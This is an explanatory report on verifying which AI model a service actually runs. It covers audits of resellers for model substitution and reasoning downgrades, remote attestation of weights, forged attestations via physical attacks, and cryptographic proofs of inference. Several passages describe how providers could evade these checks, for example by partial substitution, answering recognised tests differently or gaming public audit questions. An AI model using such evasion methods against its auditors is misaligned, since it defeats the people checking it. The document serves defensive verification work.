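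Between September and December 2025, a study tested eight models at each of three resellers, 24 endpoints in all. Its main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match in a database of known models' answers. Eleven endpoints, or 46 per cent, matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from that model's answers in the database.

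To measure the error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the named model and three that served substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the correct models in 3 per cent of trials and missed the substitutes in 5 per cent, while Gao and colleagues' older test missed them in 19 per cent. If the 3 per cent rate held for the resellers, false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures. That rate may not hold, because six endpoints cover few of the ways real services differ.

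The results are stronger evidence that something was wrong than of which models the resellers were using instead. At two resellers, the answers sold as GPT-5's most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tests. That is hard to accept here, because Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, scored 3 per cent when they ran it on the same exam. LLMmap can only identify models in its database, which may not have included the real substitute.

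*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later audited other services with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The model repeatedly gives the same specific answer to each of these questions, sometimes a wrong one, and other models seldom give that answer. In controlled trials, the test caught all 155 substitutions by models of the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 46 trials on endpoints serving the model they named, 30 of them with altered settings, but 46 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent. On six commercial platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Auditing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

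*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, services that forward customers' prompts to other companies' models. The relays offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked each model on each relay 25 questions, five times each, and compared its accuracy with the official API's. They flagged 14 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. In the worst case, a relay's Claude Opus 5 was correct 41 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the official one.

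The researchers repeated the test on 35 of the combinations 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. One relay that had passed the first time now sometimes returned the answer that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This is consistent with a service that sends some of its traffic to an older model. But the researchers did not test the official APIs against themselves in the same way, so nobody knows how many flags would have changed even if the relays had not.

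Wu and colleagues do not accuse any relay of substitution, and they kept the relays anonymous. One flagged relay wrapped every request in instructions meant for a coding assistant, which could have lowered its accuracy. They also found problems unrelated to the model's identity. Five relays reported at least 4,200 more input tokens (the units of text by which services charge) than the official API did for identical requests. They could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that relay charged customers for the excess.

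It is unclear whether a low price is a warning sign. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten that charged the official price or more, but a difference that large could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, and believe this refutes the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful. But they tested only 24 endpoints, so they could easily have missed one.

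### Auditing reasoning effort

A service can also use the right model and still deliver less than the customer paid for. All three resellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model in LLMmap but answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 per cent for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning, the text it generates to work through a problem before answering. Many newer models let customers choose a reasoning effort, such as low or high, and customers pay for the extra text that higher effort generates.

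*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a test of whether a service applies the reasoning effort a customer pays for. The test needs no reference copy because it compares the service with itself. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at a lower effort, and a program marks both answers. If the service treats the two requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The chance of the paid effort winning seven times in a row would then be (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 per cent, and seven straight wins are enough for the test to certify the service. The auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, and the test will still certify a service that ignores the paid setting at most 5 per cent of the time.

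The test worked for 20 of the 27 models tried, and each certification cost between a tenth of a cent and $3.70. It did not work for some of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because even at low effort they solve almost any puzzle that a program can mark. On a relay that the researchers controlled, the test certified every honest service but also wrongly certified 3.7 per cent of the downgraded ones.

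The researchers then carried out 89 audits at seven commercial relays. Sixty-nine ended in certification, but six of the seven relays failed at least once. In one failure, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 7 per cent of the puzzles at the effort level paid for and 5 per cent at low effort, compared with 94 and 6 per cent over an unaltered connection. This suggests that the relay was running the higher-effort requests at low effort. In 11 cases the researchers concluded that the relay had run low-effort requests at a higher effort, which increases the bill when customers pay by the token.

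Other failures are less convincing. Two relays had nearly identical results for GPT-6.1 Sol, about 90 per cent at the paid effort and 70 or 72 per cent at the lower one. The researchers' rule classed one as a downgrade and the other as an upgrade, although the paid effort scored clearly higher at both relays. Certification is the stronger result, but it shows only that the effort setting had an effect. A relay could still be certified if it sent every request to a cheaper model with a working effort setting.

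### The need for a trusted reference

All these audits except the test of reasoning effort need a reference copy of the model that the auditor trusts. For closed models, this means trusting the developer. If a developer quietly served a cheaper version to everybody, the reference copy would be that version too, and the comparison would show no difference. A safety tester could save answers from the version it examined and later compare them with the public API's answers. That might reveal a change, but not whether the developer had deceived the tester or merely updated the model.

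Official models change without notice. Over about a month in late 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Liu ran the same test on Gemini 3 Flash on four dates, through a connection that left requests unaltered. The advantage of high effort over low ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points. An auditor who relies on old reference answers may blame a reseller for a change the developer made. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting fresh official answers for each round, but that requires access that many of the resellers' customers don't have.

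Small or partial changes also take many queries to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and their test detected the substitution only 4 per cent of the time. When the relay replaced half the answers, the test detected it 78 per cent of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports better results with a different test, which detected substitution 85 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of requests were affected, though only for pairs of models already found easy enough to tell apart. A provider that recognises a test can also answer it differently from ordinary requests.

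### Evidence about behaviour and evidence about bytes

Unlike a signed hash, these tests provide evidence only about a model's behaviour, not its bytes. A quantised copy of the named model can never match the original's hash, but it can pass a behavioural test if its answers are similar enough, and similar answers may be all the customer cares about.

In practice, the tests can be too sensitive to help much. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compares providers that offer the same model and reports detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. It attributes these to quantisation and to the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic.

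A statistical test also evaluates an endpoint over a period of time, so it can't verify any single answer. A pass means that the auditor found no difference during the audit. An endpoint that used a different model for one request in a hundred would usually pass, and the customer who received that answer couldn't tell. A signature can cover a single answer, but the customer still has to trust the provider's claim about which model produced it. Researchers hope to replace that trust with hardware attestation of the server or a cryptographic proof for each answer.

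Signatures and audits could support each other. A reseller accused based on an audit can currently deny having sent the answers, because nothing proves that it sent them. If providers signed every answer, as Sharif proposes, an auditor could prove which answers it received and which model the provider named for each.

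## Servers that attest which weights they run

A provider can sign an answer and still lie about which model wrote it. With remote attestation, the server's processor signs part of the evidence, much as the chip in a signing camera does. A customer's software can check the processor's report before sending a prompt, without having to collect hundreds of answers.

### From the chip's key to the weights

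Suppose a hosting company sells access to Heron, the invented model whose files a laboratory signed. A customer wants evidence that the company's servers run the laboratory's weights.

The processor signs its report with an internal key that the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, has certified. The customer's software traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, as a validator does for a camera. A valid signature shows that a genuine processor produced the report, as long as the manufacturer handled its keys properly and nobody has extracted the processor's key.

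Next, the processor hashes the software that the protected part of the machine loads at startup. This is usually the firmware and operating system of a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so the host can't read it. The hash, called a measurement, identifies the software exactly but doesn't show that the software is safe, so the customer has to trust whoever reviewed it.

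The program that receives prompts and runs the model needs a measurement too. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that if the source code is public and rebuilding it always gives the same bytes, anyone can compute the expected measurement. If the program is secret, its developer supplies the value, and the customer learns only that "something with this digest is running". The program could pass prompts to a cheaper model on another machine, much as Nikon's Z6III signed pictures it had not taken. Only people who have inspected the program can rule this out.

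An ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights at all. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models on attested servers, points out that a server loads its weights from disk after the processor has taken the start-up measurement. The company's Modelwrap software solves this by building a Merkle tree, as Sharif's draft does for training documents, over 4-kilobyte blocks of the weight files. The start-up settings, which the processor measures, contain the tree's final hash, or root hash, *r*. Whenever the server program reads a block, the operating system checks it against *r* and returns an error if it doesn't match. In simplified form:

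measurement = H(start-up software, *r*), report = Sign(chip key, (measurement, *p*))

Here *p* is a public key that the server uses to receive encrypted prompts. The measurement commits the machine to weights it has not loaded yet. Tinfoil argues that checking a signature after a download gives less protection, because a malicious host could alter the files on disk after the check.

The server program can also hash the weights itself and include the hash in the report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a research system that does this once at start-up. The system then issues an attestation for each answer that ties the output to the weights, the inputs and the operator's fixed instructions.

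With either method, the processor never checks the weights, so the customer relies on the measured software to check them. Tinfoil's checks also stop once the weights are in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of the calculation. After that, the customer relies on the server program not to change them.

Finally, the customer's software compares the report with a published value. Tinfoil puts the root hash in a public configuration file and records the measurements for each release in a public log. If the weights are public, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap and check whether the root hash matches. The quantised copy of Heron would have a different root hash, so a company that served it would have to publish that hash or fail the check. If the weights are secret, a match shows only that they have not changed since the company published the hash.

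The customer's software must then encrypt the prompt with *p*. As Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, the key has to be part of the evidence because otherwise a server could present a reassuring report and have the customer encrypt the prompt for a different machine.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented large system of this kind is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed it to keep everyone except the user, including Apple's staff, from seeing the data in a request.

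Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device decides whether to trust a server. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code that runs on PCC in a log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. A device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days, along with some of the security-critical source code. Researchers can run a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac.

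Outsiders can therefore inspect a good deal, but mostly as compiled programs. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the client software for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), point out that Apple has not released the full source and that nobody outside can rebuild the programs to compare them. They also found that the live servers accepted access tokens whose signatures the researchers had blanked out. The published source included a check on those signatures, but Apple had apparently not switched it on. This shows that reading the source is not enough to know how the servers behave, although the check is unrelated to the model's identity.

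Apple promises less about the model than about the software. It says that the attestation includes all the code on a server, but says only that the model files have the same integrity protection as the code. That protection should prevent undetected tampering, but it does not let a user identify which weights produced an answer. A contents list of Apple's current security guide, reproduced by ConductAtlas, also mentions "cloud-distributed assets" that help manage a running server's behaviour. The logged software may therefore not fully determine how a server answers.

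Dittmar and colleagues faced this question themselves when they tested the PCC model between December 2025 and early March 2026, because Apple announced a new model during that period. To find out whether the model had changed, they repeated some of their earlier requests and got the same results. This was a small behavioural audit of the kind used on resellers. If researchers who know the system this well have to compare answers, an ordinary user can't expect PCC's attestation, which in practice covers the software, to identify the model.

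A log entry also reveals little about what a program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of PCC with two versions of a photo-processing program and entered both in its log. They sent 27 photographs to each. Both versions passed the same checks and returned identical JPEGs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

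The experiment does not show that Apple retains anything, and it left out the main safeguard in Apple's design, which is that outsiders can examine every program in the log. An outsider examining the second version might well have noticed the extra step. But the researchers are right that this protection comes from inspection, since the cryptography worked correctly for both programs.

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps a verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware and still approves all the software. Hardware from at least two independent vendors must support the attestation of any component that could leak user data. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the attestation chain.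 *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines so that others can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

Extending PCC to Google's machines makes it less dependent on trust in Apple. In its own data centres, Apple designs the processor, writes the server software, operates the machines and supplies the model, so a PCC attestation there is Apple's statement about its own system. Outside checks include an observer from another organisation, who monitors the inspection of new servers, and an assurance report from Ernst & Young on the system that prepares servers for use, published in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). On Google's machines, part of the evidence comes from Intel and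 NVIDIA hardware, and those companies have less reason to care which model Apple runs.

### Other services in 2025 and 2026

Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp in April 2025. Google followed in November with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). The Hacker News (2025) reports that the system's trusted servers rely on an AMD-based TEE. Google claims only that hardware of its own design gives the TPUs security "comparable to a typical TEE". The servers attest to one another before they exchange user data.

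Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. The review was more thorough than the outside scrutiny in C2PA's conformance programme. However, according to NCC Group (2025), the scope excluded the platform based on AMD's technology, so the review did not examine the hardware protection on which the attestation depends.

The AI developer Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the customer's software refuses to connect if the server is running unexpected code. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular published a design paper on such systems in 2025. The paper mentions a second use, protecting a developer's weights from theft.

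These services exist mainly to keep prompts secret from the operator or weights secret from the host. Customers seldom seem to ask for proof of the model's identity, and in February 2026 Tinfoil wrote that it had not seen another provider offer a comparable guarantee about the weights. Such a guarantee is not technically difficult to provide, since Modelwrap uses a component that Android phones have relied on since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. But customers would still have to trust the hardware and the people who reviewed the software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that no private AI cloud is "fully verifiable to users today".

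### Linking secret weights to an audit

Even a perfect attestation of a closed model's weights gives the customer a hash that means nothing to anyone outside the company. Imamura's proposal, published in October 2026, would make the hash meaningful to outsiders without disclosing the weights.

It uses two attested programs. The first is an auditor, whose code must be open to inspection so that anyone can work out its measurement. The developer gives it the secret weights *w* inside a TEE. The auditor hashes them, runs a published test, such as one for resistance to prompts that try to hijack the model, and puts the result in a signed report. The second program is an open-source server, which hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its own attestation. Leaving out some fields, the two reports are:

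audit report = Sign(chip key 1, (auditor's measurement, H(*w*), test settings, result))

server report = Sign(chip key 2, (server's measurement, H(*w*)))

A customer checks both signatures, compares the two programs' measurements with their public code, and confirms that H(*w*) is the same in both reports. If all three checks pass, the server has loaded the weights that achieved the result. The developer cannot substitute a better model's report, because the hashes would differ.

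This kind of attestation is the most direct answer so far to the worry that a developer might give safety testers one version of a model and sell another. The link between a model and its test results depends on the two processors and on programs that outsiders can read, whereas in C2PA's chain it depends on the developer's word.

Imamura concedes that developers could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so a published result doesn't show that the model passed every audit. Imamura proposes that customers specify which audits they require. But if the questions are public, a developer could also train the model on them in advance, which would make the report accurate but misleading. A tester could avoid this by keeping the questions secret until the audit, though Imamura's design makes the test settings public.

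An audit certificate also stops verifying if the chip maker finds a flaw and revokes the version of its technology that the certificate depends on. The developer then has to repeat the audit on a corrected machine. This is inconvenient but safer than ignoring a revocation, as validators did in the Nikon case.

So far the proposal is mostly a design. Imamura's working prototype runs a security checker on Python programs and does not handle language models. But the audit half does seem feasible for large models. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an experiment by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on Tinfoil's servers. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in a TEE on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, together with a tool that records the model's internal activity. Pour Demain proposes that an auditor receive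 the results of an agreed test but never the weights.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing barely slows calculations inside a GPU. Most of the delay comes from encrypting traffic between the GPU and other chips, so a service's slowdown depends on how its software moves data between them.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Protection reduced throughput, the amount of text the server produces in a given time, by about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system. With standard software the reduction was 30 to 40 per cent, which they attribute to avoidable settings. They work for the company Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, but they reported the high ones too.

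Pour Demain's results on the older H200 show a similar range. Protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in normal operation and by 33.4 per cent with the monitoring tool attached. Most of the difference arose because the researchers had to turn off a feature to use the tool. That feature lets the main processor send the GPU one instruction for each new token instead of hundreds. Any server would be slower without it, but a protected server slows more because each instruction has to cross the encrypted link.

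*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput loss stayed fairly stable as load increased, although the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

Checking the weights adds little overhead. On a fast disk, Tinfoil's verification made a model take about 80 per cent longer to load, but loading typically happens only once, when the server starts. After that the model ran at full speed. The hashes added about 0.8 per cent to the storage needed. A provider that tunes its software carefully can therefore attest its weights with modest overhead, so performance is no longer a strong reason to refuse.

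### When the operator owns the machine

In 2025, academic researchers used physical equipment costing less than $1,000 to forge attestations on current server processors from Intel and AMD.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories but said that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, disagrees, calling physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

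Which of them is right depends on who holds the machine and why the customer wants an attestation. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company mainly wants to protect its data from hackers and other customers' software. The cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own hardware to read one customer's records, so the chip makers' position is reasonable for this use.

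Attestation is much weaker when the customer wants to check the operator. A company suspected of serving a cheaper model owns or controls the machine, can work on it in private for as long as it likes, and would save money on every request. A thousand dollars is trivial compared with those savings. Schneier's objection is correct in this case, because if physical attacks are out of scope, the attestation depends on the good behaviour of the party it is supposed to check.

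The attack also affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which depends on the processor's attestation. An operator with a stolen key could therefore run a model with no protection while the attestation reports looked normal. Signatures from two vendors provide independent evidence only if someone with access to the machine can't defeat both with the same attack.

Apple, unlike Intel and AMD, includes physical attackers in PCC's threat model. It takes detailed images of a server's components before sealing the server and switching on a tamper sensor, then checks the hardware again when it reaches the data centre. It also routes requests so that an attacker who controls one server can't direct a chosen person's data to it. These measures should work well against intruders and corrupt employees. They help much less against a dishonest operator, because Apple carries out most of the checks itself.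 The routing wouldn't help at all, since a company that wanted to save money by running a cheaper model wouldn't need to target particular users.

Like an AI company running its own servers, a camera's owner has the device in hand and may have a reason to deceive. But the server is in some ways the harder case. An AI company employs engineers who could attack a chip, which most photographers have neither the skill nor the desire to do. A forged server attestation could also cover millions of answers, while a forged camera signature usually affects a few pictures.

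Servers are easier to check than cameras in other ways. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but camera makers cannot supervise every photographer. An auditor can also send a server the same questions repeatedly, whereas a photograph may record an event that nobody can repeat. An operator who forged attestations would still have to return answers close enough to the advertised model's to pass a statistical test, so combining attestation with behavioural audits works better than using either alone.

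Revocation should also be more effective for servers than for cameras. A customer's software can check the processor's certificate each time it connects, while a validator may check a photograph years after the camera signed it. Apple's new camera mode, which uses PCC to develop pictures, tries to address this problem. 9to5Mac reports that if Apple finds that a sensor may have been compromised, it may revoke that sensor's earlier authentications too. Nikon's timestamped pictures also needed retroactive revocation.

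One defence against physical attacks is to keep the machine away from anyone with a reason to cheat. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the attested auditor and suggests cloud companies, whose data centres are hard for outsiders to enter. A neutral party could host the server that answers customers for the same reason. Neutral hosts may be hard to find, though, because several large cloud companies also develop models. Google, for example, hosts part of PCC and helped build the Apple models that run there.

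NVIDIA has published a design for another arrangement, in which a developer's secret model runs on the customer's own machines. The customer, as operator, would be harmed by a substituted model, so it has no motive to forge evidence about which weights are running. The risk from a physical attack would instead fall on the developer, because the customer might use one to copy the weights.

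## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced an answer

An operator with physical access to a server may be able to forge its attestations. A cryptographic proof of inference avoids this weakness because it does not depend on trusted hardware. The provider proves that it knows weights *w* that fit its published commitment and that, for a request *x* and an answer *y*,

*y* = Run(*w*, *x*)

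In C2PA's chain and in Sharif's signed answers, customers have to take the provider's word for this equation. Here they can check it.

The customer's software needs only the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof. It runs a public checking program on an ordinary processor, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it doesn't reveal the weights, any instructions the operator added to the prompt, or any hidden reasoning. The customer can give all four items to a court or a journalist, who can run the same check.

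Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, is an example of a large calculation that can be checked without repeating it. Suppose a server claims that the product of two matrices *M* and *N*, each with 4,096 rows and columns, is *P*. Repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion steps. The checker can instead pick a random vector *v* and compare *M*(*Nv*) with *Pv*, which takes about 50 million steps. If even one entry of *P* is wrong, the two results differ for almost every choice of *v*. The server must commit to *P* before it learns *v*, or it could choose a wrong *P* that passes the test.

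Proof systems apply tests of this kind to committed numbers that the checker never sees. They also have to cover every step between the multiplications, so the provider needs a lot of computation to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more.

### FlashProve

Anthropic introduced the FlashProve system on 2 November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. It developed the system with researchers from institutions including EPFL and MIT, and has released the code. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

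*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a competing system, describes what FlashProve proves. FlashProve works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for any one token. By default, a proof shows only which token the model ranks first after a text of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but checks each against a looser criterion than being ranked first. FlashProve does not check the random choices that most services make among likely tokens. The researchers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a computer proof checker, but only tested the software that implements it.

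Anthropic gives two examples of cheating: a routing service that substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the customer. In both cases the developer is honest, so signed answers like Sharif's would protect the customer with much less computation. A proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the customer doubts the developer. Anthropic mentions one such use, checking whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

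### Why a proof of an integer copy can fail

Proof systems work with whole numbers and exact rules. Servers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

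A GPU adds thousands of products in an order that can depend on how many other requests it is processing. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers on different runs. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may change too.

FlashProve and most earlier systems avoid the problem by replacing the model with an integer copy, in which every rounding step has one correct result. The proof then covers only the copy. A provider that serves the original floating-point model will sometimes return an answer that the copy would not have given, and it cannot prove that the model produced that answer.

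According to Solberg, FlashProve's copy and the 16-bit model ranked different tokens first at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of Wikipedia texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the copy is based on a 4-bit version of the weights. If disagreements at the lower rate were independent, the two models would agree on every token in fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens. Real answers are probably more predictable than Wikipedia text, but long ones could still fail often. A looser criterion for agreement reduces these failures, but the proof then shows less.

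Solberg's more direct approach is to serve the integer copy itself. The proof then matches the answer bit for bit, but customers get a slightly different model. The integer copy of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher. Copies of two newer Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Many customers would accept that loss, though a provider would have to rebuild its service around the copy.

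Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that failed proofs can also leak secrets, because whether an honest provider can prove an answer depends on hidden numbers inside the model. Even if only about one answer in a million failed, an attacker who sent about a million requests would have a substantial chance of learning something about those numbers.

### What FlashProve-Next commits to and records

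Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026. It checks a random sample of the calculation to prove statements about the floating-point model that the provider serves.

The provider first publishes a commitment called model_id, which fixes the weights exactly as deployed, so a quantised copy needs a different model_id. It also fixes the operator's hidden instructions, the rule and secret key that determine the model's random choices, and the rounding error allowed for each type of operation. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model from its deployment, and the commitment covers the model and much of the deployment. An operator that changes its hidden instructions must therefore publish a new model_id, although it can reuse the part that commits to the weights.

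A setup proof shows that the provider formed the commitment correctly. The provider makes this proof once and publishes it with the model_id. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 600 million weights, making the proof took about an hour on a consumer GPU and produced a 353-megabyte file.

The weights also have to stay secret no matter how many answers the provider proves. Each proof that publicly opens parts of the commitment reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs from Sable would be enough to recover them. FlashProve hides the weights but can prove at most 688,127 batches with one commitment. Song removes this limit by opening the commitment only inside the zero-knowledge proof.

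While the model answers, the recording software copies the inputs and outputs of the model's main operations without changing them. Once the answer is complete, the provider builds a Merkle tree over these records and commits to its root hash. The customer chooses a random number and includes it in the request, so the provider can't reuse an old answer and its proof.

The provider cannot predict which operations it must prove until it has committed to the records. It then hashes the request, the full answer and those commitments, and uses the hash to select operations at random, favoring those that require more computation. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir method, lets the provider make the selection without contacting the customer.

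For each selected operation, the proof takes the recorded inputs and the committed weights, recomputes the result, and compares it with the recorded output. In most cases the test is

|recorded output − recomputed output| ≤ *t*

where *t* is the largest rounding error that the committed rules allow for that operation on those inputs. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors from earlier operations do not accumulate. Checking only at the end of each layer would be useless: on Qwen3-0.6B, the provable tolerance was typically more than 10⁸⁷ times as large as the layer's own contribution to the result.

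In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honestly computed operations fell outside the tolerance. When Song simulated 8-bit weights, the errors in failed checks were typically at least 55 times the tolerance.

A default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, caused more trouble. It let the GPU round some intermediate sums more coarsely than the committed rules allowed. With this setting, three-quarters of the prompt-processing results from two types of operation on Qwen3-0.6B fell outside the tolerance, some by a factor of 31, so an honest provider using it could not have proved its answers. Changing this and one other numerical setting reduced throughput by 1 to 3 per cent.

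### 105 random checks

Suppose that at least half the work in one pool of operations is bad, meaning that it fails the tolerance test or depends on a nearby earlier step that does. Song measures work by its computing cost. Each random check then has at most a one-in-two chance of missing the bad work. The checks are independent, so the chance that all 105 miss it is at most

(1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

A dishonest provider could discard an unlucky selection and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, or about 18 billion billion, over the lifetime of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

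2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

which is about 1 in 2.2 trillion. Song's limit for all types of failure together is 2⁻⁴⁰, twice as much, so half of it remains for other weaknesses, such as two records with the same hash. With 104 checks, missed samples alone could use up the whole allowance.

A full proof draws 315 checks from three separate pools, which cover processing the prompt, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. The pools are separate because generating a short answer to a long prompt is a small part of the total work, so checks drawn from a single pool would seldom cover it. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, for example, generating the answer accounts for only about 5 per cent of the work.

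If the customer or an auditor supplies the random selection after the provider has fixed its records, the provider can't make repeated attempts in private. Song then allows for only 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a somewhat higher risk, about one in a million. Under these assumptions, 51 checks per pool, or 153 in all, are enough.

The guarantee covers only deviations above a public threshold. At the default setting, a valid proof gives no assurance about bad work that makes up less than half of a pool. The provider has therefore not proved that the whole answer is exactly right, though readers who see "proof" beside odds of one in trillions will probably assume so.

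For a threshold *σ*, the number of checks *k* must satisfy (1 − *σ*)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 per cent raises *k* from 105 to 691, and the proof then requires about 6.6 times as much computation. The provider can choose the threshold, so customers need to treat it as part of the claim.

Song argues that a high threshold is still useful because the usual ways of saving money affect most of an answer. Tests on Qwen3-0.6B support this for changes to the whole model. When Song substituted a smaller model or quantised the weights to 4 or 8 bits, all the work counted as bad. In a separate test with only 12 checks per proof, the checking program accepted the one honest answer and rejected 13 dishonest or malformed ones, including answers from a quantised model and a model with altered hidden instructions. Nobody seems to have run comparable tests on a model as large as those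 that companies sell.

### A lighter protocol with a weaker guarantee

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues presented a sampling protocol that needs much less cryptography. The server commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The client picks one output value at random and recomputes it from the values that feed into it. The client then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

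Following a path works better than checking isolated values. In the researchers' experiments, different models' calculations typically diverged only in the later layers, so an isolated check in an early layer would probably pass even if the wrong model produced the answer. In tests with models that behaved very differently, the path check always detected the substitution.

This is an experimental result, whereas the security of full proofs follows from stated cryptographic assumptions. The protocol is meant to detect a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one, so it offers little assurance about a substitute that behaves similarly. It also reveals the values it opens, which contain information about the model. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the protocol for providers that answer many queries and face a penalty if an audit catches them cheating.

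### What the proofs cost

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, the early benchmark for language models, in 2024. Song and Solberg describe it as proving whole inferences, but Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say in *DeepProve* that zkLLM covered only particular components of the calculation. Their own system proves every token of an answer.

The systems below prove different things about different models, so the costs don't form a ranking.

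| System | Model | Hardware | What the proof covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | One inference by an integer copy, with hidden weights | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | One H100 GPU | By default, one token after 1,024 others, with hidden weights | 71–93 times prefill time |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Every token from an integer model; does not protect the weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41–50 times inference across its tests |
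| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | One machine | Every token of an answer, in zero knowledge | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
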